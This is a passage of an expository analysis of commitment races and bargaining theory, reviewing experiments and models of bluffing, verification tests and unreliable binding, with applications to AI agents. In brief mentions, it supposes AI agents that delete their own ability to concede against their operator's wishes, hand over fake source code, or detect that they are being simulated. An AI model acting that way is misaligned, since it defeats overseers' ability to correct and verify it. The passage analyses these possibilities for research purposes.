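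Müller (1999), in *The quality of the signal matters*, found that the results came from the quality of the signal, not from followers giving way simply because they knew the other player had moved first. The published version of the original experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game instead of three and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. However, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, summarize the published results as showing that play did converge on the outcome without commitment when noise was high. That would be expected at error rates above 25%, where the equilibrium with frequent commitment no longer exists.

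Leaders do less well when the players have more options. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) had pairs of players choose how much to produce for a shared market. The follower saw either the leader's exact output or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, but they didn't exploit the advantage fully. Followers who saw an aggressive choice tended to produce slightly more than was best for themselves, apparently as a punishment. Hildenbrand's (2010) survey of such experiments, *Cournot or Stackelberg competition*, notes that leaders get nearly the full predicted advantage in games with two options each, but that results with 20 options each look more like those of ordinary market experiments, where leaders tend to hold back. Huck and Müller's game may therefore overstate how well commitment works.

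### Demands that the other side may not see

The experiment by Fischer and colleagues is closer to a commitment race, because the players bargain over a fixed sum and can lose all of it. The first mover demands part of 100 points and cannot revise the demand. The second mover sees the demand with a probability known to both players, and then accepts or rejects it. Otherwise, the second mover knows only that a demand has been made, and must make one too. If the two demands add up to more than 100, both players get nothing.

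Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 can be an equilibrium when the second mover sees nothing. Fischer and colleagues therefore predict the demand using risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when the players are unsure which one the other expects. If *w* is the chance that the second mover sees the demand, the predicted demand *x* satisfies (1 − *w*)*x* = 100 − *x*. The left side is what the first mover risks on average from a clash of unseen demands, and the right side is what the second mover risks when it has to name a demand.

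Sixty people played 60 rounds, with the chance of being seen varying from round to round. The last column combines both kinds of breakdown in the published counts:

| Chance of being seen | Predicted demand | Average demand | Clashes when unseen | Rejections when seen | All breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 7% | 0% | 6% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 38% | 11% | 19% |
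| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 43% | 22% | 24% |

First movers asked for more when the other side was likely to see the demand, though much less than the theory predicts. Bargaining broke down about four times as often when the chance of the demand being seen was 90% as when it was 10%. This supports part of the argument that unverifiable commitments are safer, since first movers whose demands were rarely seen mostly asked for half.

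There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this result to AI agents. First, at the 90% level, 90 of the 111 breakdowns happened because second movers saw a demand and rejected it, even though any positive offer was worth more to them than nothing. AI agents that care only about their payoff in a single encounter would not do this. Second, people have an obvious fallback in the equal split, which was the most common demand at every level. AI agents with different ideas of fairness, like those in Kokotajlo's example, may have no such fallback and could clash over unseen demands much more often.

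### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

For AI agents, these results apply best to honest mistakes, such as a check that runs on an outdated copy of an agent's code. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe earlier work on commitments between computer agents as dealing with programs that are transparent to each other. Rare accidental errors would depart only slightly from that transparency, and the mixed equilibrium and the students' behaviour give little reason to think such errors would stop agents from binding themselves. AI followers might reason more carefully than the students did, but careful reasoning alone does not lead to Bagwell's outcome, because it is just as consistent with the equilibrium in which commitment is frequent.

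In these models and experiments, also, only one side can commit and the order of moves is fixed, so they cannot show how often two agents would bind themselves at once. In the games with noisy signals, the leader has no control over the errors. Huck and Müller's leaders had to put their real choice inside the envelope, and the experimenters wrote the signal on the outside. An AI agent that has not bound itself may be able to write its own signal, and then the argument about signals that are easy to fake applies instead.

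## When bluffs can sometimes be detected

An agent that writes its own signal may still make mistakes when faking a commitment. A responder can ask to see the claimant's code, run a copy of it on test cases, or look for records of when it supposedly bound itself, and any of these checks may expose a fake. The argument that easy faking ends the race assumes that nobody can detect a fake, while Bagwell's model assumes that all errors are accidental. A realistic check would probably fall between these two assumptions, catching some fakers, missing others, and occasionally failing an agent that really is bound.

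### Adding a test to the example game

The calculation here is an illustration worked out for the example game, not a published result. As before, the claimant demands 8 out of 10, every claimant says it is bound, and a share *g* of them really are. The responder now runs a test before it answers. A bound claimant passes with probability *t* and a faker passes with probability *f*. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the claimant is bound:

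- after a pass, *gt* / [*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*]
- after a fail, *g*(1 − *t*) / [*g*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*)]

The responder should still concede if this chance is above 0.6 and refuse if it is below. Suppose half of all claimants are bound and the test is right 90% of the time for both bound and unbound claimants, so *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. A pass raises the chance from 50% to 90%, and a fail lowers it to 10%, so the responder should concede after a pass and refuse after a fail. If only 5% of claimants are bound, a pass raises the chance to just 32%, so the responder should refuse either way.

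The test gives the claimant a reason to bind only if binding yields more on average than faking. If the responder follows the test, a bound claimant gets 8 when it passes and 0 when it fails, which averages 8*t*, where *t* is its probability of passing. A faker gets 8 when it passes and falls back to 5 when it fails, which averages 5 + 3*f*, where *f* is its probability of passing. Binding is therefore better when 8*t* is more than 5 + 3*f*. If the test is equally accurate for bound claimants and fakers, its accuracy must be above 8/11, or about 73%.

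When the test is less than 73% accurate, the argument about easy faking still holds. If binding has any drawback for the claimant, faking is the better choice however the responder uses the result, so nobody binds. The argument therefore doesn't depend on fakes being undetectable. A test that catches seven in ten fakers still gives nobody a reason to bind if it also fails three in ten claimants who are bound.

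That last condition matters because failing the test lowers a bound claimant's payoff by 8, while passing it raises a faker's by only 3. A test that passes every bound claimant makes binding worthwhile even if it catches very few fakers, but a test that catches every faker does so only if it passes at least 62.5% of bound claimants.

The required accuracy also depends on the stakes. For a demand of 6, binding is worthwhile only if the test is more than 86% accurate, because a concession gains the claimant only 1 more than an even split, while a claimant that the test wrongly fails loses 5. If a collision leaves each side with −55 instead of 0, the accuracy required for a demand of 8 rises from 73% to about 95%. An agent that fears an outcome like war therefore has good reason not to bind itself when the responder's test is mediocre.

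### A tipping point

With the 90% test, and if binding itself costs nothing, the game has three equilibria:

| Share of claimants bound | What the responder does | Claimant's average | Responder's average | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses everyone | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| One in seven | Refuses after a fail, concedes after 72% of passes | 5.22 | 4.29 | 5% |
| At least 93% | Concedes to everyone | 8 | 2 | 0% |

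When nobody is bound, every pass is a mistake, so the responder ignores passes. When at least 93% are bound, a claimant that fails is still more than 60% likely to be bound, so the responder ignores failures. When one in seven is bound, a claimant that passes has exactly a 60% chance of being bound, so the responder is willing to concede some of the time. It concedes just often enough that binding and faking are equally good for the claimant.

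One in seven is a tipping point, so a population would not stay there for long. If the share of agents that bind is slightly higher, responders concede after every pass, so binding earns 7.2 and faking earns 5.3. More agents then bind, and the share climbs towards 93%. If the share is slightly lower, responders refuse everyone, binding earns 0, and the share falls to zero.

Without a test, if binding lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, agents switch to faking until nobody believes them. The test stops this switch early. Suppose binding lowers the payoff by 0.1. As soon as the share of claimants who are bound drops below 93%, responders start to refuse claimants who fail the test, which hurts fakers much more than bound claimants. The share settles at about 93%, with responders refusing after about one failed test in twenty.

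Making claims partly checkable can start a race that would not otherwise happen. Suppose that 20% of those who demand 8 are bound for other reasons, like the purchasing agent with a fixed price ceiling. Without a test, no other agent gains by joining them. With a test that is 90% accurate, the same 20% is enough to start a race. The tipping point falls as tests improve, from 27% at 80% accuracy to 1.5% at 99%.

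The table shows no collisions once nearly all claimants are bound, but some occur when fewer are. While responders follow the test, they collide with every bound claimant that fails it. These collisions happen in 5% of encounters when half of claimants are bound, and in 9% when just under 93% are.

### Which convention lasts

The equilibria alone don't show where a population of agents will end up. Massey studied this in a bargaining model. Its main numerical example uses the payoffs of the example game, divided by ten. The claimant either commits or bluffs, and the responder either concedes or refuses. With some probability, the responder discovers a bluff and refuses, and the claimant settles for 5. The model also fits a case where the responder discovers the bluff only after the deal and uses it to renegotiate. A real commitment never looks like a bluff, so *t* is 1.

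Massey imagines two large populations, claimants and responders, who meet repeatedly. At each step, a randomly chosen agent switches to the strategy that does best against what the other population is currently doing. Very occasionally, it makes a mistake and picks a strategy at random. The populations settle into one of two conventions. Either claimants commit and responders concede, or claimants bluff and responders refuse. Only a run of mistakes can move them from one convention to the other. If mistakes are rare enough, the populations spend nearly all their time in the convention that takes more mistakes to leave.

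Suppose responders detect one bluff in six. If all claimants commit and all responders concede, one responder in eleven refusing by mistake is enough to make bluffing the better choice. If all claimants bluff and all responders refuse, conceding becomes the better choice only when five claimants in nine commit by mistake. The bluffing convention therefore lasts, even though responders catch some bluffs.

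Massey shows that, given these payoffs and large populations of equal size, commitment wins if more than 5/7 of bluffs, or about 71%, are detected. (This is close to the 73% found above only by coincidence, since the two calculations make different assumptions and answer different questions.) When 90% of bluffs are detected, ending the convention of bluffing takes 13% of claimants, and ending the convention of committing takes 35% of responders.

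Better detection thus ends up hurting the responder. If the responder catches 75% of bluffs instead of 70%, claimants commit instead of bluffing, and the responder's payoff falls from 5 to 2.

Much weaker detection can have the same effect if the responder can also pay for a reliable look at whether the claimant is bound. Massey's example is a firm that bribes a union official to reveal the union's real position. Go back to the case in which one bluff in six comes to light, and let a look cost 0.1:

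1. Everybody is bluffing and refusing, and then 5% of claimants commit by mistake. Looking now pays for itself, because one time in twenty it turns a collision into a payoff of 2.
2. Responders start to look. Once five in eight of them do so, a committed claimant earns 8 × 5/8 = 5, as much as a bluffer, and beyond that point it earns more.
3. Claimants switch to committing. Once nearly all of them have done so, looking is a waste of 0.1, and responders concede without it.

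It now takes 5% of claimants switching to end the bluffing convention, but it still takes 9% of responders switching to end the commitment convention, so commitment lasts. Responders get 2 instead of 5 because they could check for bluffs, even though eventually none of them does. Each responder that gave up some payoff to check was acting sensibly at the time.

The finding fails if looking lowers a responder's payoff too much. With these numbers, bluffing persists if the loss is above about 0.18. The finding also fails if bluffs are discovered only when someone looks. A bluffer then does as well as a committed claimant against responders who concede without looking, so a single responder that refuses is enough to make bluffing better than committing.

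An outside option for the claimant has a similar effect. Suppose the claimant can take a deal worth 6 elsewhere instead of bargaining. Claimants who get 5 by bluffing will leave for that deal, so the next one to commit by mistake will be the only claimant that responders meet. Responders then do best to concede, and other claimants return and commit. Massey finds that commitment wins in large populations for any outside option worth between 5 and 8, as long as bluffs are sometimes detected.

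In another version, the responder gets a noisy reading between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher if the claimant is committed. Unlike in the main model, a committed claimant can now look like a bluffer. A responder that counted every reading above one half as a pass would be right 75% of the time. Massey finds that bluffing wins if the demand is above 7.5 and commitment wins if it is below, so the demand for 8 fails. This result depends on an assumption about how claimants react to what responders did last, which Massey admits is hard to justify.

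Massey acknowledges weaknesses in the method. If leaving one convention takes 1,000 mistakes and leaving the other takes 1,001, the theory selects the second, although in practice either would last extremely long. The result also depends on which mistakes agents can make. Massey shows that adding an absurd option, such as a ruinously large bribe to the claimant's negotiator, can stop the theory from selecting a single convention. Massey therefore allows only sensible options.

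For AI agents, the assumption that mistakes happen independently may matter most. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, and one faulty update could make them all err in the same way at once. A switch between conventions that requires 5% or 9% of a population to err simultaneously is very unlikely among people who act separately, but an ordinary software fault could cause one among copies of a model. Shared faults therefore make switches more likely, and make the number of mistakes a switch requires a poorer guide to which convention lasts.

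### Why detection can hurt the side that uses it

The harm to the responder doesn't depend on a theory of rare mistakes. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, for instance by running its source code, and so learn exactly what it will do. In one example, the player who may be simulated has one move that is better for it whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, it makes that move, and the simulator gets 2 while the other player gets 1.

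If the simulator can simulate the other player, that player has a reason to choose the move that seems worse. The simulator will see the choice and adapt to it, so the simulator gets 1 and the other player gets 2. This second equilibrium exists even when simulation is free and voluntary. The original equilibrium also remains in that case, but small mistakes are enough to destabilize it, and it disappears if somebody pays the simulator to simulate.

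Detecting bluffs can hurt the detector and still raise the combined payoff. Kovařík and colleagues point out that in games like Chicken, subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Bargaining by letter is such a game. If one side can reliably simulate the other, the simulated side binds itself and gets 8, while the simulator gives way and gets 2. There are no collisions, and the total rises from 6.4 to 10, though the simulator gets 1.2 less than the 3.2 each side would otherwise get.

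That good result requires simulation that is perfectly reliable and available to only one side. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Simulation also fails if the agent can tell it is being simulated.

Other models give more favorable results for lie detection. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018), a sender makes a true or false claim about itself to a receiver whose detector has both false alarms and misses. One application is the honeypot, a decoy computer that a network's defender disguises as a real one. As in the example game, the receiver ignores the detector when one type of sender is common enough, and both sides randomize when the types are more evenly mixed. In the paper's numerical results, deceptive senders sometimes gain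 from a very accurate detector. But the receiver never loses from a better detector, as long as the balance between misses and false alarms stays the same.

The difference probably arises because a honeypot cannot turn itself into a real server. The sender in this model can change what it claims but not what it is, so better information mostly helps the receiver. A claimant in a commitment race, however, can respond to better detection by actually making the commitment it claims. The responder then learns the truth more often, but it is also more likely to face a real commitment, which is worse for it than a bluff.

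Senders that cannot make their claims true can still undo much of the benefit of detection by lying more. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a sender that wants the receiver to act and can commit in advance to how often it will lie. In their example, acting is right for the receiver one time in three, and the receiver acts only if it thinks acting is at least 50% likely to be right. Without detection, the sender lies in half of the cases where acting is wrong, which leaves the receiver just willing to act on its word.

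A detector that exposes some lies makes the remaining claims more believable, and the sender cancels out this extra trust by lying more. Under Min and Ederer's formula, the sender lies in two thirds of the bad cases if the detector exposes a quarter of lies, and in all of them if it exposes half. The detector helps the receiver only if it exposes more than half of lies. The same pattern holds with a low rate of false alarms, which make the sender worse off.

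Better detection can even hurt the receiver if the sender can stray from its announced policy. In Min and Ederer's model, when the policy binds the sender only a third of the time, the receiver's payoff rises at first as detection improves, but drops from 0.375 to 0.333 when the detection rate passes 25%. Below that rate, the receiver doesn't believe the sender's unexposed claims and learns only from the lies that the detector exposes. Once detection passes 25%, the receiver finds unexposed claims credible enough that the sender can mislead it.

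The tipping point in the example game similarly depends on when responders trust a pass. With a more accurate test, fewer claimants need to be bound before responders believe a pass. At 99% accuracy, responders start to concede to claimants who pass while more than 98% of all claimants are still faking.

All of these results depend on conflicting interests. Balbuzanov (2019) finds in *Lies and consequences* that if the sender and receiver want partly the same things, even less than a one-in-two chance of detecting a lie can make complete honesty possible. The claimant and responder both want to avoid a collision, but they want opposite things from the claim itself.

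### Trusting a test too much

The analysis so far assumes that the responder knows exactly how accurate its test is. A responder that overestimates the test's accuracy can do far more damage than one with no test, because it will refuse claimants that are really bound.

Suppose that 85% of claimants are bound and the test is right 75% of the time for both bound and unbound claimants, but the responder thinks it is right 95% of the time. When a claimant fails the test, the responder puts the chance that the claimant is bound at 23%, and refuses. The true chance is 65%, so it should have conceded. A responder that knew the test's real accuracy would concede to everyone and never collide. The overconfident responder collides with every bound claimant that fails the test, which happens in 21% of all encounters.

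Refusing after a fail is a mistake that barely hurts the responder. It gets 1.73 on average by refusing and would get 2 by conceding. Fails occur in about a third of encounters, so it loses only 0.09 per encounter. But each collision destroys the whole surplus of 10, so the two sides together lose about 2.1 per encounter, and nearly all of that loss falls on the claimants. A responder that cares only about its own payoff has little reason to correct the mistake.

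The responder would also be slow to notice its error from payoffs, because they vary so much between encounters. At the usual standard of two standard errors, telling an average payoff of 1.73 from one of 2 would take about 310 refusals after a fail, or about 960 encounters. A responder that recorded its collisions would notice much sooner, because it would expect about two in ten such refusals and see six or seven. This kind of overconfidence should therefore fade among agents that meet often and record their collisions. It is most dangerous in rare, high-stakes encounters, where agents have no record to learn from.

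Claimants won't necessarily correct the error either. Against a responder that follows this test, a claimant gets a payoff of 6 by binding itself and 5.75 by faking. If the act of binding reduces that payoff by less than 0.25, claimants keep binding themselves despite the collisions, and the share who are bound rises further. A responder that knew the test's accuracy would stop acting on failed tests once 82% of claimants were bound. An overconfident responder keeps acting on them until the share reaches 97%, when 24% of encounters end in collision. Its own loss is then about 0.41 per encounter, which gives it more reason to check the test's accuracy.

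Some evidence suggests that people make this kind of mistake, though it concerns lies in general and not commitments. Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* describes an experiment in which people could consult an algorithm before judging whether a statement was false. The researchers told them that it detected lies better than humans, yet only a third of those who had the choice asked for its verdict. Köbis, one of the researchers, suggests that people are overconfident in their ability to spot lies, and also says that they are willing to act when the algorithm calls something a lie. An AI responder might be better calibrated, but its confidence would have to come from trying the test on claimants whose real status it knew, and such cases may be hard to find.

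A responder can also put too much trust in a passed test. Suppose only 20% of claimants are bound, with the same 75% test. A claimant that passes is then 43% likely to be bound, so the responder should refuse everyone. If it mistakenly thinks the test is 95% accurate, it estimates that chance at 83% and concedes after every pass. Fakers then earn 5.75 on average instead of 5, and the responder loses 0.30 per encounter.

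This overconfidence reduces collisions at first. Responders that refused everyone would collide with every bound claimant, or in 20% of encounters, while conceding to claimants that pass the test cuts that to 5%. But conceding also makes binding more attractive, since it now earns 6 instead of 0, slightly more than faking. Responders that know a test is 75% accurate start to trust passes only when a third of claimants are bound, while those that think it is 95% accurate start at about 7%. Overconfidence therefore lets a race begin with far fewer bound agents, and it causes collisions once most claimants are bound.

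But if fakers learn to pass the test more than a third of the time, agents do better by faking a commitment than by binding themselves, provided the responder trusts every pass and refuses after every fail. Agents then stop binding themselves. The responder keeps conceding to fakers who pass, and because it concedes, it never finds out that they weren't bound.

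## When both sides try to bind and the binding may fail

The analysis of tests and bluffs covered cases where only one side could bind itself and its commitments always held. In a commitment race, both sides can try to bind themselves, and either attempt may fail. A union leader may find that the members will forgive a retreat. An AI agent may delete its own ability to concede, only for its operator to restore an earlier copy that still has it. Such an agent was not bluffing, because it really tried to bind itself, but it can still back down, as a bluffer can.

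Unreliable binding is not necessarily less dangerous than reliable binding. Miettinen (2022) reviews the research in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* and concludes that if binding has a cost and may fail, some waste can become unavoidable, even when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

### An uncertain price for backing down

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first rigorous treatment of Schelling's argument. In Crawford's model, two sides state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns what it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. A side usually loses nothing by backing down, but sometimes it would lose more than any deal is worth. Neither side knows its own potential loss when it makes its demand, and neither learns the other's before deciding whether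 to back down.

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyses a version of this situation that is easy to apply to a surplus of 10. Let *q* be the chance that an agent turns out to be stuck with its demand. An agent that isn't stuck is free to back down or hold out. If two free agents both back down, they settle halfway between their demands. If a free agent backs down against a stuck one, it gets what the stuck agent's demand leaves. Two stuck agents reach no agreement.

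Suppose *q* is 10% and both agents plan to ask for 5. One of them considers asking for 5.5 instead:

- In 1% of cases both are stuck, and it loses the 5 it would have had.
- In 9% of cases only it is stuck, and it gains 0.5.
- In 81% of cases both are free, they meet halfway, and it gains 0.25.
- In the other 9% it backs down and gets 5 as before.

The agent asking for more gains about 0.2 on average. The other agent, if free, does better by backing down (4.73 on average) than by holding out for 5 (4.5 on average), so the even split doesn't last. There is an equilibrium in which both ask for 5 + 5*q*, which is 5.5 here. A free agent then does equally well by holding out or backing down, and it would hold out against any larger demand. The two agents collide when both are stuck, which has probability *q*², or 1%.

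Dutta proves that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of a collision. Crawford finds that peaceful equilibria typically exist when *q* is high. When *q* is 90%, an agent that asked for more than its half would collide 81% of the time, and no increase in its share could make up for that. But both agents asking for 9.5 is also an equilibrium, with the same 81% collision rate. In this model, then, stronger binding makes collisions avoidable, but it can also turn them from rare to very frequent.

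### How a small chance of failure makes conflict likely

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion by adding a small cost, *c*, for each attempt to bind. Each agent decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to try to bind itself to some demand. Both then see which attempts worked. Two unbound agents split the surplus evenly, an unbound agent gives in to a bound one, and two agents bound to incompatible demands get nothing.

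Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, considered commitments that never fail. In the example with a surplus of 10, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. No agent binds itself to 5 or less. By staying flexible it gets at least as much and saves *c*.
2. Any two demands above 5 collide, and an agent that collides gets nothing however much it asked for. It may as well ask for all 10, which pays best if the other agent turns out to be flexible.
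3. Each agent therefore either asks for everything or stays flexible. Against a flexible agent, asking for everything yields 10 − *c* and staying flexible yields 5. Against a bound agent, asking for everything yields −*c* and staying flexible yields 0.

This leaves three outcomes: the first agent takes everything while the second stays flexible, the reverse happens, or both randomize. If *c* is 0.1 and both randomize, each binds itself 98% of the time, they collide in 96% of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of 0.1. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to damaging conflict was for one side to have nearly all the authority.

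Their 2008 article extends the model to attempts to bind that succeed only with probability *q*, and the two peaceful outcomes disappear. Suppose *q* is 90% and one agent is known to be trying to bind itself to demanding all 10. If the other stays flexible, it gets 5 when the attempt fails and 0 when it works, for an average of 0.5. If it makes the same attempt, it gets 10 in the 9% of cases where only its own attempt works and 5 in the 1% where both fail, for an average of 0.95, or 0.85 after subtracting a cost of 0.1.

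If a rival tries to bind itself to a demand for everything, an agent can gain by trying to bind itself too. When the rival's attempt works, the agent gets 0 whether it concedes or collides. When the rival's attempt fails, being bound is worth an extra 5 to the agent. If binding never failed, the agent could not gain that 5 and would save *c* by giving in. When *c* is low enough, the only remaining outcome is that both try to take everything. They collide with probability *q*², which is 81% when *q* is 90% and 1% when *q* is 10%.

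In this example, a counter-attempt is worthwhile only if the cost *c* is below 5*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.45 at 90% reliability and 0.05 at 99%. With a cost of 0.1 and 99% reliability, the three outcomes return. The prediction that almost perfect binding leads to almost certain conflict therefore holds only if *c* is also close to zero.

Both agents can see who is bound before they bargain, so poor verification doesn't cause this conflict. By then, though, they have already made their attempts, and the outcome depends on whether one agent could see the other's attempt before making its own. Miettinen describes two papers on this, by Li (2011) and by Chung and Wood (2019). If the second agent sees the first agent's attempt and the exact demand, the first leaves it enough to make a counter-attempt unattractive. At 90% reliability in the example, about 0.56 is enough. The first agent then expects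 about 9, the second expects about 1, and their commitments never conflict. This holds even if the second agent doesn't know whether the first agent's attempt worked.

Both agents do better than the 0.95 each would expect if they moved at the same time. However, the gap between 9 and 1 gives each a strong reason to make its attempt first. If attempts work less than half the time, no demand above an even split deters the second agent in this example. Miettinen adds that, by Bagwell's argument, the conflict returns if the second agent sees the demand with some noise, although that argument covers only equilibria in which neither agent randomizes.

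### Seeing the attempt but not the result

*Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* (Tatur) studies agents whose attempts to bind themselves hardly ever work. Its motivating example is Greece's 2015 negotiation with its creditors. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance that the government would back down on pensions and labor law. In July he accepted terms that violated almost all of his red lines in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Most observers had thought Greece was unlikely to stick to its red lines, so it is not obvious why Tsipras kept announcing them.

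Tatur's explanation is that even a very weak commitment shifts the compromise that follows. In Tatur's model, each side sees that the other has tried to bind itself but not whether the attempt worked. The model is otherwise much like Dutta's version of Crawford's, and two equally placed agents again ask for 5 + 5*q*, where *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. When that chance is 1%, they ask for 5.05 each and nearly always settle on 5. Tatur proves that as the chance of success goes to zero, every equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution and collisions disappear.

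The link to the Nash solution comes from the choice a free agent faces. If it holds out, it may gain the difference between its own demand and the halfway point, but it loses its whole share if the other side is stuck. Each agent therefore weighs the value of getting slightly more against the value of everything it stands to get. When these considerations balance for both agents at the same division, that division maximizes the product of their gains, as the Nash solution requires. The division need not be equal. If one agent values amounts in proportion to their size and a more cautious one values them by their square root, the Nash solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33.

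The division also depends on each side's chance of binding itself successfully. If two agents value amounts in proportion to their size and are equally good at haggling, their shares follow the ratio of those chances. An agent whose attempts work 0.3% of the time gets 7.5 against one whose attempts work 0.1% of the time. If only one side can bind itself at all, it gets essentially everything, at least once Tatur rules out some fragile equilibria. If agents can choose how reliably to bind themselves, and the other side sees that choice before deciding whether to compromise, they pick the most reliable device they have. If both raised their chances from 0.1% to 10%, the division would stay about the same, but collisions would rise from one in a million encounters to one in a hundred.

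The table compares the two approaches in the example with a surplus of 10, leaving out the cost of binding. The last column uses Dutta's formula, which gives one of multiple equilibria when *q* is high.

| Chance that an attempt works | Collisions | Average for each side | Demand when results are public | Demand when results are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 5.00 | 10 | 5.05 |
| 10% | 1% | 4.95 | 10 | 5.50 |
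| 50% | 25% | 3.75 | 10 | 7.50 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.95 | 10 | 9.50 |

The agents make far more moderate demands when results are hidden, but they collide just as often and get the same amount on average. Hiding the results narrows the gap between winners and losers but doesn't save any of the surplus.

An extreme demand backfires in Tatur's model because a free opponent, one whose own attempt to bind itself has failed, can refuse it. If attempts work 10% of the time and one agent asks for 10 while the other asks for 5.5, the second agent, when free, does better by holding out, which gets it 4.95 on average, than by compromising, which gets it about 2.5. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a free agent must accept whatever the other side is bound to. What agents can observe seems to matter as well. In Dutta's model, free agents can hold out but both agents' costs of backing down are public, and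 two demands for everything are again an equilibrium, provided the cost is either zero or prohibitive.

### When backing down is a matter of degree

Those all-or-nothing costs matter. Dutta also analyses a case where costs can take any value from zero to more than the whole surplus, and both sides learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If the two agents always face the same cost, they never collide in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, the same is true as long as high costs are at least as common as they would be if all values were equally likely.

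Demanding more is a disadvantage here. Suppose one agent demands 8 and the other demands 7. The first would get 3 by backing down and the second would get 2, so the first has more reason to back down. If the penalty for backing down is low enough that one of them will do it, the greedier agent backs down and the other gets its 7. Each agent therefore wants to be the one that demanded less, so no pair of incompatible demands is stable.

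Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen fix the chance of successful binding in advance, when it should depend on what the agents demand. The objection is fair for commitments that rest on reputation, where a leader who has demanded too much may choose to accept the penalty for backing down. It has less force for an AI agent that deletes the code it would need to concede, since that agent either can back down or cannot, whatever it has demanded. Dutta's result also depends on slight noise in what agents know about the penalties for backing down. Without that noise, collisions can return even when the penalties vary continuously.

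Agents that both hold out may also be able to try again, as in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023). In that model, an agent that concedes incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. The agents agree immediately if they know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both would rather replace. Otherwise they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. As the penalty becomes very high, the immediate agreements approach the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. Tatur's weak commitments lead to the Nash solution instead. Two capable agents could therefore each work out a "rational" division and still disagree, because they assumed different things about how binding works. Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which AI systems go to war over two definitions of fairness.

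If commitments wear off, a collision causes delay rather than a total loss. Miettinen reports that in another model with Ellingsen, from 2014, commitments decay at random and the eventual division is more equal than in the model where they last. Strikes provide some evidence for random decay, which predicts that a dispute is equally likely to end at any point, however long it has lasted. Kiefer (1988) found roughly this pattern in American labor disputes. But Fenn and Rickman (1999) found that British health insurance claims became more likely to settle as time passed, and in other models, delay comes from agents that imitate stubborn ones.

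### Groups that need everyone's consent

With more than two agents, the outcome depends heavily on whether each has a veto. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, working paper, 2023; later version 2025) adds commitment attempts to a standard model of legislative bargaining. In each round, every member can try to bind itself to reject any offer below some threshold. Each attempt succeeds independently with a fixed probability, and everyone sees which ones succeeded. A randomly drawn member then proposes a division, and the proposer's own commitment lapses. If the proposal fails, a new round begins with new attempts.

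Under unanimity, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists. Equilibria without delay exist only if attempts to bind are reliable enough and the group is small enough, and delay gets worse as the group grows. This may be because larger groups are more likely to have two members bound to incompatible demands. Suppose every member tries to bind itself to more than half of the surplus, so that no proposal can satisfy two bound members, and each attempt works 10% of the time. At least two of the members who are not proposing will then be bound 1% of the time in a group of three and 23% of the time in a group of ten.

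Delay disappears under any voting rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one member to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg restrict this result to equilibria in which members do not condition their behaviour on earlier rounds. A proposer can leave out whichever member demands the most, so members compete to be included, and one who commits to an aggressive demand can end up with nothing. This does not happen in two-sided bargaining, because a deal between two agents always needs both. For AI agents, being able to deal with somebody else may therefore discourage aggressive commitments as much as any change in what they can verify.

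### What people do when they can bind themselves

Writing in 2022, Miettinen found no clean laboratory test of these models, though a doctoral dissertation by Giwa (2010) reported results in line with Ellingsen and Miettinen's predictions. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, have since tested commitments that always work. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. There were three versions:

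- In the ultimatum game, the proposer made an offer without knowing the smallest amount the responder would accept. Self-interested players should leave the proposer with all 12 euros.
- In the second version, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw. The responder should commit to 10 euros and get it.
- In the third, both could commit at the same time. Many pairs of commitments that add up to 12 are equilibria, but the proposer can only lose by committing if there is any doubt about what the responder will do. It should therefore stay flexible, and the responder should again get 10.

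Responders in fact committed to only about half the money. When both sides could commit, responders stayed even closer to half, and proposers also committed to half, although they had nothing to gain by it. In the later rounds, players in both versions with commitment received nearly all the money, while players in the ultimatum game still lost a significant amount to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

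Reliable commitments thus helped people reach agreement. This is less of a problem for the gloomier models than it looks, because the experiment left out the two features that drive Ellingsen and Miettinen's result. Its commitments were free and never failed, and in theory peaceful outcomes can survive under those conditions, as Miettinen's review explains. The players could also fall back on an even split, as in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, and AI agents may not have that option.

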